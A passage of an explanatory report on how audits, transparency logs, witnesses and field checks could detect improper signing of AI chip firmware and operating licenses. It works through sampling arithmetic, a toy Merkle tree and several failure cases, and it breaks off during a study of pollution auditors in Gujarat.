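# Audits, public logs and outside monitoring as checks on AI chip firmware signers

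## What an AI chip firmware signer does and how it could be checked

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Each chip has firmware, low-level software that it loads when it starts and that controls its clocks, memory and links to other chips. Recent data-center chips load firmware only if it has a valid digital signature, which can be produced only with the right private key (a long secret number). The organization that holds this key, today normally the chipmaker, is called the signer. The signature check serves an ordinary security purpose, which is to keep intruders from loading their own software.

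Several groups of researchers have proposed using the same machinery to control whether a chip keeps working. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described an "operating license" that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically and without which a chip would stop working. This license is a signed message, separate from the export license that a government grants to a seller. A regulator could refuse to renew operating licenses to shut off smuggled chips or to slow AI development in an emergency.

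Such a scheme gives great power to whoever holds a few secret keys, and it is unclear how outsiders could know that the signer signs only what it should. No chip-license signer has yet operated at scale in public view. The closest commercial example is Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock functions on Intel's chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a precedent. Most of the useful evidence comes from other fields, above all from certificate authorities (CAs), which sign the certificates that browsers use to recognize websites. CAs are subject to audits, public logs and rules set by browser makers, in a system called web PKI.

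### The signature check at startup

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into its products. To sign a firmware file, the signer computes the file's hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file. Working out the private key from the public key is supposed to be infeasible, and the security of the scheme depends on this.

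When the chip powers up, a small program fixed in its circuitry at the factory runs first. It reads the firmware, computes its hash, checks the signature against the built-in public key, and starts the firmware only if the check passes. Engineers call this secure boot. In Nvidia's H100, a separate security device does this before the processor may start, according to the product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024).

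A passing signature check shows that someone used the private key to sign exactly this file, but not who signed it or whether the signer's rules allowed it. The chip therefore cannot detect an improper signature, which is a valid signature on firmware or a license that the signer's rules did not allow. Any check for improper signatures has to happen outside the chip.

Old firmware is also a risk because its signature stays valid. If version 7 has a security hole that the signer fixes in version 8, an attacker can still reinstall version 7, and the chip will accept it. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores a minimum version number in memory that can only count upward, such as a row of microscopic fuses that burn once, and refuses to load any version below that number. Once the owner has installed version 8 and raised the minimum to 8, the chip will no longer load version 7.

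This applies only to that chip, though. Petrie notes that a flawed release remains usable indefinitely on every chip whose minimum version has not been raised past it, and the same must hold for a release the signer should never have signed. The detection delay (the time from an improper signature to its discovery by someone able to act) is therefore only the first part of the period in which the release can do damage. After discovery, someone still has to raise the minimum on chips whose owners may prefer the bad version.

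### A license to run

Petrie's 2024 design, offline licensing, adds a second signed object, the license. Petrie wanted the simplest scheme that a firmware update could deliver to chips already sold, and roughly guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. A regulator signs each license, a small file containing the number of permitted clock cycles, the ID of the one chip it is for, and an ID of its own. Petrie's example permits a quadrillion (10^15) cycles, which is a little under seven days of use at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

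After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a license and runs four tests. The chip ID in the license must match its own. The license ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, which stops an owner from reusing a license. The allowance must be a sensible number (not negative, for instance), and the signature must be valid under the regulator's public key. If the license passes, the chip records the license ID, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero, it stops computing unless it finds another license. None of this needs a network connection. Someone can carry the license into an isolated data center on a drive, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

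Some practical difficulties affect what an outside checker would see. The record of used licenses must be kept in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits for this record, so each license would have to cover a long period of use. Any unused allowance is lost when the chip loses power. Owners might also stockpile licenses in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator require an attestation before it signs more licenses. An attestation is a report, signed by the chip, of which firmware it is running and, in this case, which licenses it has used.

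The regulator signs licenses with one private key, and the chipmaker signs firmware with another. The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware file, which the chipmaker's signature protects from tampering. Whoever signs the firmware can therefore replace the regulator's key or ship a version with no license check. Monitoring only the licenses leaves the more powerful key, the chipmaker's, unchecked.

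### Later designs

Later proposals change what the signer signs and how often. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes moving the license check from firmware into the silicon. Thousands of small circuits across the chip would each generate a random number and block a piece of the chip's ordinary logic until it received a license made for that number. An attacker with physical access would have to defeat most of these circuits without breaking the chip. Because the public key is hardwired, a firmware signer could no longer replace it, but neither could anyone else if the private key were stolen. Petrie suggests using separate keys for separate batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. The signer would also have to sign far more often. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and two licenses per circuit per day, would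 require two billion signatures a day.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more general device, in which the chip and a separate processor sit inside a protective enclosure. The processor checks the chip's work against rules that the authorized parties can change by signing new firmware. Licenses in this scheme could also require a minimum firmware version, which is one way to get an owner who prefers the old version to update. With a three-month license, the owner could still delay the update for up to three months.

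*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits that slow a chip by degrees instead of switching it on or off. The circuits restrict the chip's internal memory and bandwidth, and in simulation they cut its speed by up to 80 percent when an eighth of the resource remained. The command to slow down could come from a trusted authority, in which case the chip would have to verify it cryptographically, and someone would have to sign it. An owner could probably mistake a modest slowdown for a fault, which would be hard to do with a complete shutdown.

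These are still designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and classes on-chip metering of computation as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The paper also places enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

### Who could hold the keys

The chipmaker is the obvious candidate to sign firmware, since it already has the key. Opinions differ on who should sign licenses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe chips that need periodic authorization from the compute provider. Petrie would keep chipmakers out of the decision, because a company that sells chips has its own reasons not to refuse a customer. In the 2024 design, a regulator decides and signs, and the chipmaker only passes the licenses on. *Toward a Global Regime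 for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the job to a central authority, which could use it as a "pause button" for AI development. Scher and Thiergart mention the other party to a treaty as a possible signer. O'Gara and colleagues leave this open as a policy question.

Several parties could also sign jointly. In a k-of-n scheme, the chip holds the public keys of n parties and accepts an update only if at least k of them have validly signed it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine major states as the signers. They expect each state to insist on a veto, because without one the other states could approve rules that throttle the chips it mainly uses.

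Whoever holds the signing keys has power over every chip that accepts their signatures. If all the chips of a model carry the same public key, one firmware signature works on all of them. A license, by contrast, names a single chip, so its signer can let one customer run and stop another. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could abuse this power. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the people an AI agent affects vote on whether it may keep running. It likewise concludes that whoever holds the license key is the governance authority.

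Careful signers keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key but does not release it. This makes the key harder to steal but does nothing to ensure that a given signature was proper.

Petrie and Aarne briefly note that it is easy to prove that a party signed an update, by showing the signature, but that proving it did not sign something would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key. An outsider who wants assurance that a signer has signed only what it should needs this second, harder kind of proof. They sketch one approach, in which the device that holds the key puts a serial number on everything it signs, and leave the details to further research.

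### Audits, logs and field checks

The traditional check is a periodic audit. Certificate authorities (CAs) usually undergo a WebTrust audit, in which an accounting firm examines the CA against published criteria. The CA's management first asserts in writing that over a given period, normally a year, it followed its stated practices and met the criteria. The auditors test that assertion by reading procedures and records, questioning staff, looking at how the CA creates and guards its keys, and examining a sample of what it signed. They then give a written opinion on whether the assertion is fair, qualifying it where they found otherwise. For a chip signer, the criteria might cover who may approve a firmware release, how many people are needed to use the key, and what evidence a license application needs. An auditor can examine the signer's internal operations, but only after the fact, and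 works largely from the signer's own records. Mozilla, in *Auditor Compliance*, concedes that even with common criteria the result depends on the expertise, diligence and trustworthiness of the individual auditors, and that nobody audits the auditors in a way the public can easily judge.

A transparency log is a public list to which entries can be added, but from which nobody can remove or change one without detection. Website certificates are already logged this way under Certificate Transparency, and major browsers reject a certificate that arrives without a log's signed promise to include it. A chip signer would log the hash of every firmware release and some record of every license, probably in disguised form, since a plain list would expose who owns how many chips. The log's operator condenses the whole list into one hash and signs it. A short series of further hashes, called an inclusion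 proof, can then show that a particular entry is in the list. The log makes improper signing detectable but does not prevent it, so a monitor has to look for entries that should not be there, such as a firmware hash that matches no announced release. A dishonest operator could still show one list to monitors and another to chips, which is known as a split view. Some systems therefore add witnesses, who check that no entries have been removed and countersign the log's state. A dishonest signer can also leave a release out of the log if the chip will run firmware without an inclusion proof.

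A field check examines the chips in use. In attestation, a chip hashes the firmware it has loaded and signs the hash with its own key, and the checker compares the hash with those of the approved releases. In a location check, a chip answers a message from a server at a known place, and the response time shows the maximum distance between them. Inspectors can also visit, count the chips and look for tampering. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would allow inspections, attestations by companies or location pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The main advantage of a field check is that it can find firmware that appears in no one's records. But in Petrie's account, the chipmaker keeps track of the public keys used to verify attestations, so if it also signs the firmware,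 an outside checker has to rely on the company it is checking. The checker also has to be able to reach the chips, and Aarne and Petrie note that an owner could claim to have lost some in transit while running them in a secret data center.

### Seven failures

Each check's usefulness depends on what has gone wrong. The first four of the seven failures below result in an improper signature. Even a thorough search through signatures may miss the last three, which do not.

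1. A thief copies the private key and uses it elsewhere. A smuggling ring with a copy of the regulator's key makes fresh licenses every week for two thousand chips that the regulator believes to be scrap. The signer's own records stay clean, because the signer signed nothing. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key is not enough.

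2. An insider or intruder gets improper firmware signed through the normal process. An engineer slips a change into a routine release that makes the usage meter stand still, and the release team signs it along with everything else. Here the key never leaves its HSM and the paperwork is in order.

3. A government compels the signer to sign secretly for chosen chips. Under a sealed order, the chipmaker signs firmware that copies data out of one foreign company's data center and will load nowhere else. Aarne and Petrie describe a close relative: a state agrees with its treaty partners on stricter firmware, then secretly signs an extension of the old version for some of its own data centers.

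4. The signer grants a license on false facts about the customer. A shell company applies in the name of a hospital network, and the regulator licenses five hundred chips that really serve a military laboratory. Key, procedure and signature are all sound, and only the facts are wrong.

5. Key custody is weak but has not yet done harm. Two officers are supposed to hold separate smart cards that together unlock the firmware key, and both cards lie in the same desk drawer. Poor custody need not end in theft. Petrie also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the license key, which would disable the chips permanently.

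6. A flaw in the chip makes it accept what nobody signed. An owner disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, and the chip starts home-made firmware as if the check had passed. Petrie and Aarne describe this attack, voltage glitching, as a danger to devices without specific protection against it. The signer has done nothing wrong and has no record of anything.

7. The signer wrongly withholds a signature. During a trade dispute a regulator leaves a foreign cloud company's renewal request unanswered, and ten thousand chips halt as their allowances run out. Aarne and Petrie raise a nastier version, in which a state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips refuses to sign updates for everyone else's.

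Some remedies for one failure make another worse. Each additional signature that a chip requires makes a stolen key less useful, but also adds a party that can block everyone by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider letting a single state extend the life of existing firmware, so that no veto can shut the chips down, but that same power allows the secret extension described under the third failure. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes avoiding deadlock with a permanently approved baseline version, with modest limits such as a maximum cluster size, to which any chip can always return. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that if someone finds a security hole in the baseline, nobody can patch it without the chip owners' cooperation.

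## What audits, logs and field checks can detect in principle

### Sampling the signer's records

An auditor rarely has time to examine everything a signer has signed, and usually draws a random sample instead. The chance that the sample includes an improper signature depends on the number of signings in the records (N), the number of improper ones among them (k) and the size of the sample (n). Write C(a, b) for the number of different sets of b items that one can pick from a items. The auditor can draw C(N, n) different samples, and C(N−k, n) of them contain only proper signings. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of including at least one improper signing is

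1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose a chipmaker signs 400 firmware files in a year and an auditor examines 25 of them. If one file is improper, the chance that the sample includes it is 25/400, or 6.25 percent. If four are improper, the chance of missing all of them is (375 × 374 × 373 × 372) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397), or about 77 percent, so the chance of including at least one is about 23 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of including a single improper file, the auditor would have to examine 380 of the 400.

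Samples this small make more sense when the auditor wants to know how often a procedure fails. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees audits of public companies in the United States, tells an auditor who is testing a procedure to choose a "tolerable rate" of deviations. It gives 5 percent or less as an example where the auditor wants a high degree of assurance. WebTrust auditors work under other standards, but the arithmetic is the same. If 5 percent of 400 files are deviations, that makes 20, and a sample of 25 has about a 73 percent chance of including at least one. The sample is therefore fairly good at exposing a sloppy signer, but poor at exposing a signer who signs 399 files properly and also signs one that stops the usage meter on every chip of a model.

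Under the same standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. Four hundred firmware files are few enough to examine this way, but licenses are much harder. If a little over a million chips each need a license every week, the signer issues about 60 million a year (also an illustrative figure). If one of those licenses is improper, a sample of 25 has a one in 2.4 million chance of including it.

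Website certificates pose a similar problem of volume. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules agreed by CAs and browser makers, require each CA to check a random 3 percent of its certificates at least every quarter. At that rate, the chance of including at least one of k improper items is about 1 − 0.97^k, which is 3 percent for one item, 11 percent for four and 95 percent for a hundred. The license signer would have to check 1.8 million licenses a year. Software could confirm that each is in the right format, but people would have to confirm that the customer is really a hospital network. Because each CA checks its own certificates, the rule offers little protection against a dishonest CA.

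An auditor may not recognize the improper file even when it is in the sample. If an engineer has hidden a change in a routine release, the approvals are in order, and only someone who understands the code could spot the problem. If the auditor would notice it half the time, the chance of finding the single improper file among 400 falls from 6.25 percent to about 3 percent. Unmitigated Risk's *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway?*, a blog post on website security, argues that the WebTrust system makes this worse because its auditors come from accounting and try to confirm that a certificate authority follows its documented procedures, whereas a security assessor would look for weaknesses.

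Sampling the records cannot find a signing that is missing from them. *AS 2315* makes this point about audits in general and says the auditor has to sample from another source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. A chipmaker under a secret government order could leave one file off the list it gives the auditor, and a thief who signs with a copied key creates no record. In both cases the list contains no improper signings, so k is zero and a larger sample does not help. A chip signer's nearest equivalents to shipping documents are the HSM that makes the signatures and the chips that accept them.

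### How long a yearly audit takes to report

The CA/Browser Forum requires certificate authorities (CAs) to be audited for periods of at most a year, with no gaps between them. A CA must publish each audit report within three months of the period's end or provide a letter from the auditor explaining the delay. The CA/Browser Forum's *TBR SC104* (2026), a proposed revision of the rules, keeps the same limits.

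If an audit period lasts T months and the report comes out R months after it ends, an improper signature made t months into the period comes to light T + R − t months later. For a yearly audit with a report after three months, the delay is 15 months for a signature made on the first day and three months for one made on the last. If improper signatures are equally likely at any time, the average delay is T/2 + R, or nine months. A quarterly audit with a report after one month would cut the average to two and a half months and the maximum to four.

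Those figures assume that the auditor finds the signature and that outsiders learn of it from the report. An auditor may well raise a problem with the signer sooner, but that helps only if the signer is not the culprit. If this year's sample misses the signature, it may never be checked, because next year's audit will cover a different period. Someone who plans an improper signature can also make it on the first day of the audit period. In the 2024 licensing design, one license ran a chip for a little under a week, so a smuggled chip could use about 65 improper licenses in 15 months.

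Audits can check how the signer looks after its keys better than logs can. For example, an auditor can find that both smart cards that unlock the firmware key are kept in the same drawer, which a log would not show. The CA/Browser Forum also requires audit reports to list the fingerprint (a hash) of every CA certificate that the audit covered. If audits of chip signers listed public keys in a similar way, a buyer could check whether an audit had covered the key that its chips accept.

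### A transparency log built by hand

A log can cut the delay to about a day if someone reads it. The log's single signed hash and inclusion proofs both come from a structure called a Merkle tree. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the version below as part of a revised Certificate Transparency protocol.

Hashes in a real log are typically 32 bytes long, but a toy hash function with two-digit results is enough to show the steps. The toy function combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, adding the products, and keeping the last two digits. In this example, a signer has logged four firmware files, v1 to v4, whose hashes are 17, 42, 58 and 91.

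```
            28
          /    \
        61      29
       /  \    /  \
     17   42  58   91
     v1   v2  v3   v4
```

The left pair gives 3 × 17 + 5 × 42 = 261, so its hash is 61. The right pair gives 3 × 58 + 5 × 91 = 629, so its hash is 29. Combining these gives 3 × 61 + 5 × 29 = 328, so the hash at the top, called the root, is 28. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

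Suppose a chip has received v3 and the signed root, and must check whether v3 is in the log. The inclusion proof consists of the two hashes that the chip cannot compute, 91 and 61. The chip hashes v3 to get 58, combines 58 with 91 to get 29, and then combines 61 with 29 to get 28, which matches the root. If someone had altered v3 so that its hash was 65, the same steps would have produced 50 and then 33, and the chip would have rejected the file.

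A consistency proof shows that a log has only had entries added, with the earlier ones left unchanged. Yesterday, before the signer added v4, the log had three entries and its root was 73, the combination of 61 and 58. A reader who saved 73 asks the operator to prove that today's log begins with the same three entries. The operator sends 58, 91 and 61. The reader recomputes yesterday's root, 73, from 61 and 58, and today's root, 28, from all three numbers. Both calculations use the same 61 and 58, so the first three entries are unchanged.

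If the operator had meanwhile replaced v2 with a file whose hash was 46, the left pair would have become 81 and the root 88. Sending 61 for the left pair would reproduce only yesterday's root, and sending 81 would reproduce only today's. A cheat could find other numbers that fit in the toy system, but this is infeasible with a real hash function. The standard also requires one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

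Doubling the size of a log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 60 million licenses needs proofs of up to 26 hashes, since 26 doublings cover 67.1 million entries. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 832 bytes. After ten years at the same rate, the log would have 600 million entries and need proofs of up to 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The embedded off-switch design, with two billion signatures a day, would need up to 40 hashes per proof for a year's log, but each chip would need two thousand proofs a day, totaling about 2.6 megabytes.

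transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* lists four questions: whether an entry is in the log, whether the log has only grown, whether everyone sees the same log, and whether the entries themselves are proper. Merkle proofs answer only the first two. To judge the entries, a monitor has to know what the log should contain. A chipmaker's release managers would recognize a firmware file they had never approved. Outsiders could compare the log with the announced releases, or rebuild the files if the source code were public. But a license granted to a shell company looks like any other license.

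The monitor also has to download every entry, because a log cannot prove that search results are complete. This is manageable here, since the hashes of 60 million licenses take up less than two gigabytes. In Certificate Transparency, a log typically has up to 24 hours to add a certificate it has promised to include, so a monitor that read such a log every hour would see an improper entry within about 25 hours. If nobody checks the log until after the harm is done, it is useful only for working out what happened.

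### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log. In the toy example, suppose the second version replaces v4 with an improper firmware file whose hash is 36. The second version's right pair is then 54 and its root is 53. The operator signs both roots, gives root 28 to the monitors, and gives root 53 to the chips of one foreign company.

Every Merkle proof is still valid. The company's chips receive a correct inclusion proof for the improper file, consisting of the hashes 58 and 61, which produces the root 53. Someone who saved yesterday's root, 73, can get a correct consistency proof to either version because both begin with the same three entries. Only someone who has both new roots, 28 and 53, can detect the deception, and the operator's signatures on them then prove it. Because of this attack, Laurie and colleagues tell users to treat each log as a trusted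 third party.

Readers with an internet connection could compare roots with one another. An offline chip cannot, because everything it receives comes through its owner or whoever carries the drive into the building, and that person can hand over 53 and leave out 28. The chip could save the last root it accepted and require a consistency proof from that root to the next. The operator would then have to maintain the false version for as long as the chip ran, because no genuine root could follow from 53. An inspector who read the saved root could also discover the attack. But the chip still could not detect the attack by itself, and saving the root would require memory that the owner could not rewrite, which is scarce on current chips.

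Valsorda's *Modern Transparency Logs* rejects both local consistency checks and root comparison as protection against a compromised system, probably because firmware controls what a machine saves and reports. Once the improper version is running, it can save 28 and report that instead.

Witnesses address the problem before the chip accepts anything. A witness is a separate organization that remembers the last root it countersigned. When the operator sends it a new root with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof and countersigns the root if the proof is correct. This takes little work because the witness does not examine the entries. An honest witness that has countersigned root 28 for a log of four entries will refuse to countersign root 53 for another log of four entries. The chip stores the public keys of n witnesses and accepts a root only if at least m of them have countersigned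 it. Valsorda's package for offline use contains an inclusion proof, the operator's signed root and the countersignatures, all of which a chip could check without a network.

To keep two versions of the log going, the operator needs countersignatures from m of the n witnesses on each. Any two groups of m witnesses share at least 2m − n members, and those members must have countersigned both versions, which an honest witness would not do. A split view therefore requires at least 2m − n dishonest witnesses. If the chip requires three of five countersignatures, one dishonest witness can be enough. If it requires four of five, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but two witnesses that are offline or unwilling can then block every new release. Monitors must also require the countersignatures. If they accept a root without them, the operator can show the false version to honest witnesses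 and the clean one to the monitors.

### Chips that refuse unlogged firmware

If chips check only the signature, a dishonest signer or a thief with a copied key can sign firmware and leave it out of the log. Monitors who read the log will find only the improper signatures that someone published, deliberately or by mistake.

If the chip rejects firmware that arrives without an inclusion proof and a properly countersigned root, an attacker has to publish the file before any intact chip will run it. Google's *Firmware Transparency* demonstrates this in software, with the reader playing an attacker who tries to start hacked firmware on a simulated device. Overwriting the firmware fails because its hash no longer matches the manifest (a signed description that accompanies the file). Editing the manifest fails because its signature is no longer valid. The attacker then steals the signing key and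 makes a valid signature. A chip that checked only signatures would now start the firmware, but the simulated device still rejects it because the manifest is not in the log.

Finally, the attacker adds the hacked firmware to the log, and a monitor raises the alarm. Detection is easy in the demonstration because the monitor searches for a word planted in the hacked file. Real malicious firmware would not contain such a word, and the first warning would more likely come from a vendor noticing a release it had not made. The log would not necessarily stop the attack either, since an attacker who needed only a few hours could publish the file, use it and accept being caught.

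The firmware signer must also be unable to change the code that requires the inclusion proof. On chips already sold, the startup program is fixed in the circuitry and checks only a signature. An update could make the firmware require inclusion proofs for licenses, because the firmware does the license check, and could also make it check the next update before installing it. But someone who could write directly to the chip's storage could still install a validly signed version without these checks, and the startup program would accept it.

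Engineers are moving website certificates towards compulsory logging. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes that a certificate authority certify a website by adding an entry to its own log. Other organizations check that the log works correctly and countersign it. The certificate consists of the entry, an inclusion proof and the countersignatures, so it cannot be complete until the entry is in the log. A chip signer could issue firmware in the same way.

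Benjamin and colleagues wrote the draft partly because signatures designed to resist quantum computers are large. They compare a compact current signature of 64 bytes with 2,420 bytes for one post-quantum scheme. For a chip license, an 832-byte inclusion proof, the operator's signature and four countersignatures would total about 1.2 kilobytes today and 13 kilobytes with the post-quantum scheme. Either fits easily on a drive carried into an isolated data center. Their design also lets logs delete entries for certificates that expired long ago. A firmware log could not safely delete old entries, because a chip keeps accepting old firmware until someone raises its minimum version.

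### When a dishonest log can escape blame

Certificate authorities, logs and monitors can be dishonest, alone or together, so it is hard to work out by hand what Certificate Transparency guarantees. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) did this with Tamarin, a program that searches a formal description of a security protocol for attacks. If Tamarin finds none, it can prove that none exist in the model. Their model assumes that the attacker controls the network and can corrupt certificate authorities, logs and monitors, but cannot break the cryptography.

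Treitz and Künnemann tested for accountability, which means that if a browser accepts a certificate whose contents the certificate authority (CA) never properly verified, the evidence should identify every party that caused this and no innocent one. Without logs, if a dishonest CA signs a false certificate, only an outsider who checks with the website's owner, for instance by telephone, can assign blame. In plain Certificate Transparency, a monitor takes over this task. They proved that this system is accountable if both the monitor and the logs are honest.

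Dishonest logs can keep a monitor from detecting a false certificate. Tamarin found an attack in which the CA signs a false certificate and the logs sign promises to include it, which is enough for the browser to accept the certificate. The log operators then hide the entry from the monitor, which sees nothing wrong and blames nobody. Browsers do not request inclusion proofs themselves, and requesting them would not be enough, because a dishonest log could show the entry to the browser and still hide it from the monitor. Browsers require promises from only two logs in an approved pool of seven or eight, and an attacker can choose which two. Users are therefore safe only if no more than one log in the pool is dishonest.

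An extension in Google's Chrome browser, called SCT auditing, removes the need to trust the logs. A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is a log's promise to list a certificate. Users who opt in send a random selection of the certificates they encounter, with the SCTs, to a monitor run by Google. Each certificate carries the CA's signature, so a monitor that knows which certificates are genuine can blame the CA for a false one even if the log has hidden the entry. The SCT and the missing entry together are evidence against the log.

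In another extension, called gossiping, browsers send the monitor the signed roots they have received from logs. The monitor asks for a consistency proof between a browser's root and its own. A log operator that has been keeping two versions cannot provide one, so the monitor can blame the log. Unlike SCT auditing, however, gossiping cannot show whether a CA did anything wrong. The monitor still does not have the certificate, and the root has only the log's signature on it, which is no evidence of what a CA signed. A dishonest log could even hide a harmless certificate to cause a false alarm.

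All these results assume that the monitor is honest and knows which certificates are genuine. A dishonest monitor could receive a false certificate and ignore it. Treitz and Künnemann sketch a remedy in which the monitor gives browsers signed receipts. In their model, this makes the system accountable even if CAs, logs and monitors are all dishonest, although the website's owner still has to come across the false certificate. SCT auditing also covers only the certificates that browsers send. If browsers send each one with probability p and an attacker uses n false certificates, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The analysis does not cover witnesses.

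For chips, this implies that an outside checker should collect both the signer's signature on the firmware and the chip's attestation. Only the chip signs the attestation, so the attestation does not prove that the firmware signer signed anything. A chip with a flawed startup check might be running firmware that nobody signed. Bad log entries are also harder to recognize for firmware than for websites, because a website's owner knows which certificates it has requested, while perhaps no one outside the signer knows which firmware ought to exist.

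### Sampling chips in use

The sampling formula for audits also applies to field checks. Suppose one million chips are in use, 1,000 of them run improper firmware, and an outsider obtains attestations from 3,000 chosen at random. Each chosen chip has a 99.9 percent chance of being clean. The chance that all 3,000 are clean is about 0.999^3000, or 5 percent, so the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip running improper firmware. Treitz and Künnemann's formula gives the same answer by starting from the bad chips. Each of the 1,000 has a 0.3 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance that at least one is included is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95 percent.

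As a rule of thumb, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip with improper firmware, a random sample needs about three divided by the fraction of chips that have it. The total number of chips hardly matters, so a sample of 3,000 is enough whether 1,000 chips in a million are bad or 10,000 in ten million. If only 100 in a million are bad, a sample of 3,000 has a 26 percent chance of including one, and a 95 percent chance would take nearly 30,000. If a single chip is targeted, the chance with 3,000 is 0.3 percent. Random field checks are therefore better suited to finding a smuggling ring than to finding firmware made for a few machines.

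Repeating the check shortens the delay. If the outsider draws a fresh sample of 3,000 every month, firmware on 1,000 chips will go undetected for a little over two weeks on average, and firmware on 100 chips for more than three months.

The calculation assumes that the outsider has a complete list of chips, that the owner cannot predict the sample, and that the chosen chips respond accurately. Suppose that 20,000 of the million chips never respond. The owner could place all 1,000 bad chips among them, and the outsider would then have no chance of finding one among the chips that do respond. The PCAOB tells auditors who cannot find the documents for part of a sample to consider whether their conclusion would change if all the missing items were bad. The outsider would expect to find only three bad chips in a sample of 3,000, so even three chips that don't respond could change the conclusion,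 and someone should inspect them in person.

### Comparing the signature counter with the log

An auditor can check a log for missing entries by comparing it with the HSM that holds the signing key. Suppose the HSM has a counter that goes up by one with every signature and that nobody can reset. The auditor reads it at the start and end of the year and compares the increase with the number of new log entries. If the counter has risen by 400 and the log has gained 399 entries, the signer has made a signature that it did not publish. The auditor is using the counter as a sales auditor uses shipping documents, to find transactions that are missing from the other records.

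The result depends on where the improper signature came from and whether anyone logged it:

| One improper signature | HSM counter | Log entries | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the HSM, in the log | +1 | +1 | Nothing, but a monitor may recognize the entry |
| From the HSM, not in the log | +1 | 0 | One unpublished signature |
| From a copied key, not in the log | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
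| From a copied key, in the log | 0 | +1 | One signature that the HSM did not make |

The comparison therefore catches a signer that obeys a secret order and keeps the result out of the log, but not a thief who signs elsewhere with a copied key and publishes nothing. That theft changes neither the HSM's signature count nor the number of log entries. A field check might catch it if an outsider finds a chip running firmware that is not in the log. The theft is much easier to detect if chips refuse unlogged firmware, because the thief must then log the improper file. The log will have one more entry than the HSM's signature count, even if no monitor recognizes the file.

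Comparing simple totals can mislead, however, because one unpublished signature from the HSM and one logged signature from a copied key cancel out. Signers also usually keep backup HSMs, and the auditor won't read the counter on a device they don't know about. The auditor would need to watch the key being created and account for every copy from then on. Comparing the totals only once a year also causes the same delays as a yearly audit.

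Serial numbers would solve some of these problems. If the HSM put its current count into each message before signing it, a monitor could check the log for gaps every day. An entry numbered 41,000,007 followed by one numbered 41,000,009 would mean that a license was missing from the log. A thief with a copied key would also have to number each message, and sooner or later one of those numbers would duplicate one from the real HSM, if both signatures reached the log.

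## Tests of auditors and log monitors

An audit helps only if the auditor reports what they find, and a log helps only if its monitors show people every entry that concerns them. Researchers have tested pollution auditors in India and monitors of website certificate logs. The auditors often lied, mainly because of who paid them. Ordinary software faults and limits often caused the monitors to miss certificates.

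### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. An audit firm could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, and a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

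In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these terms for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the 233 factories and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

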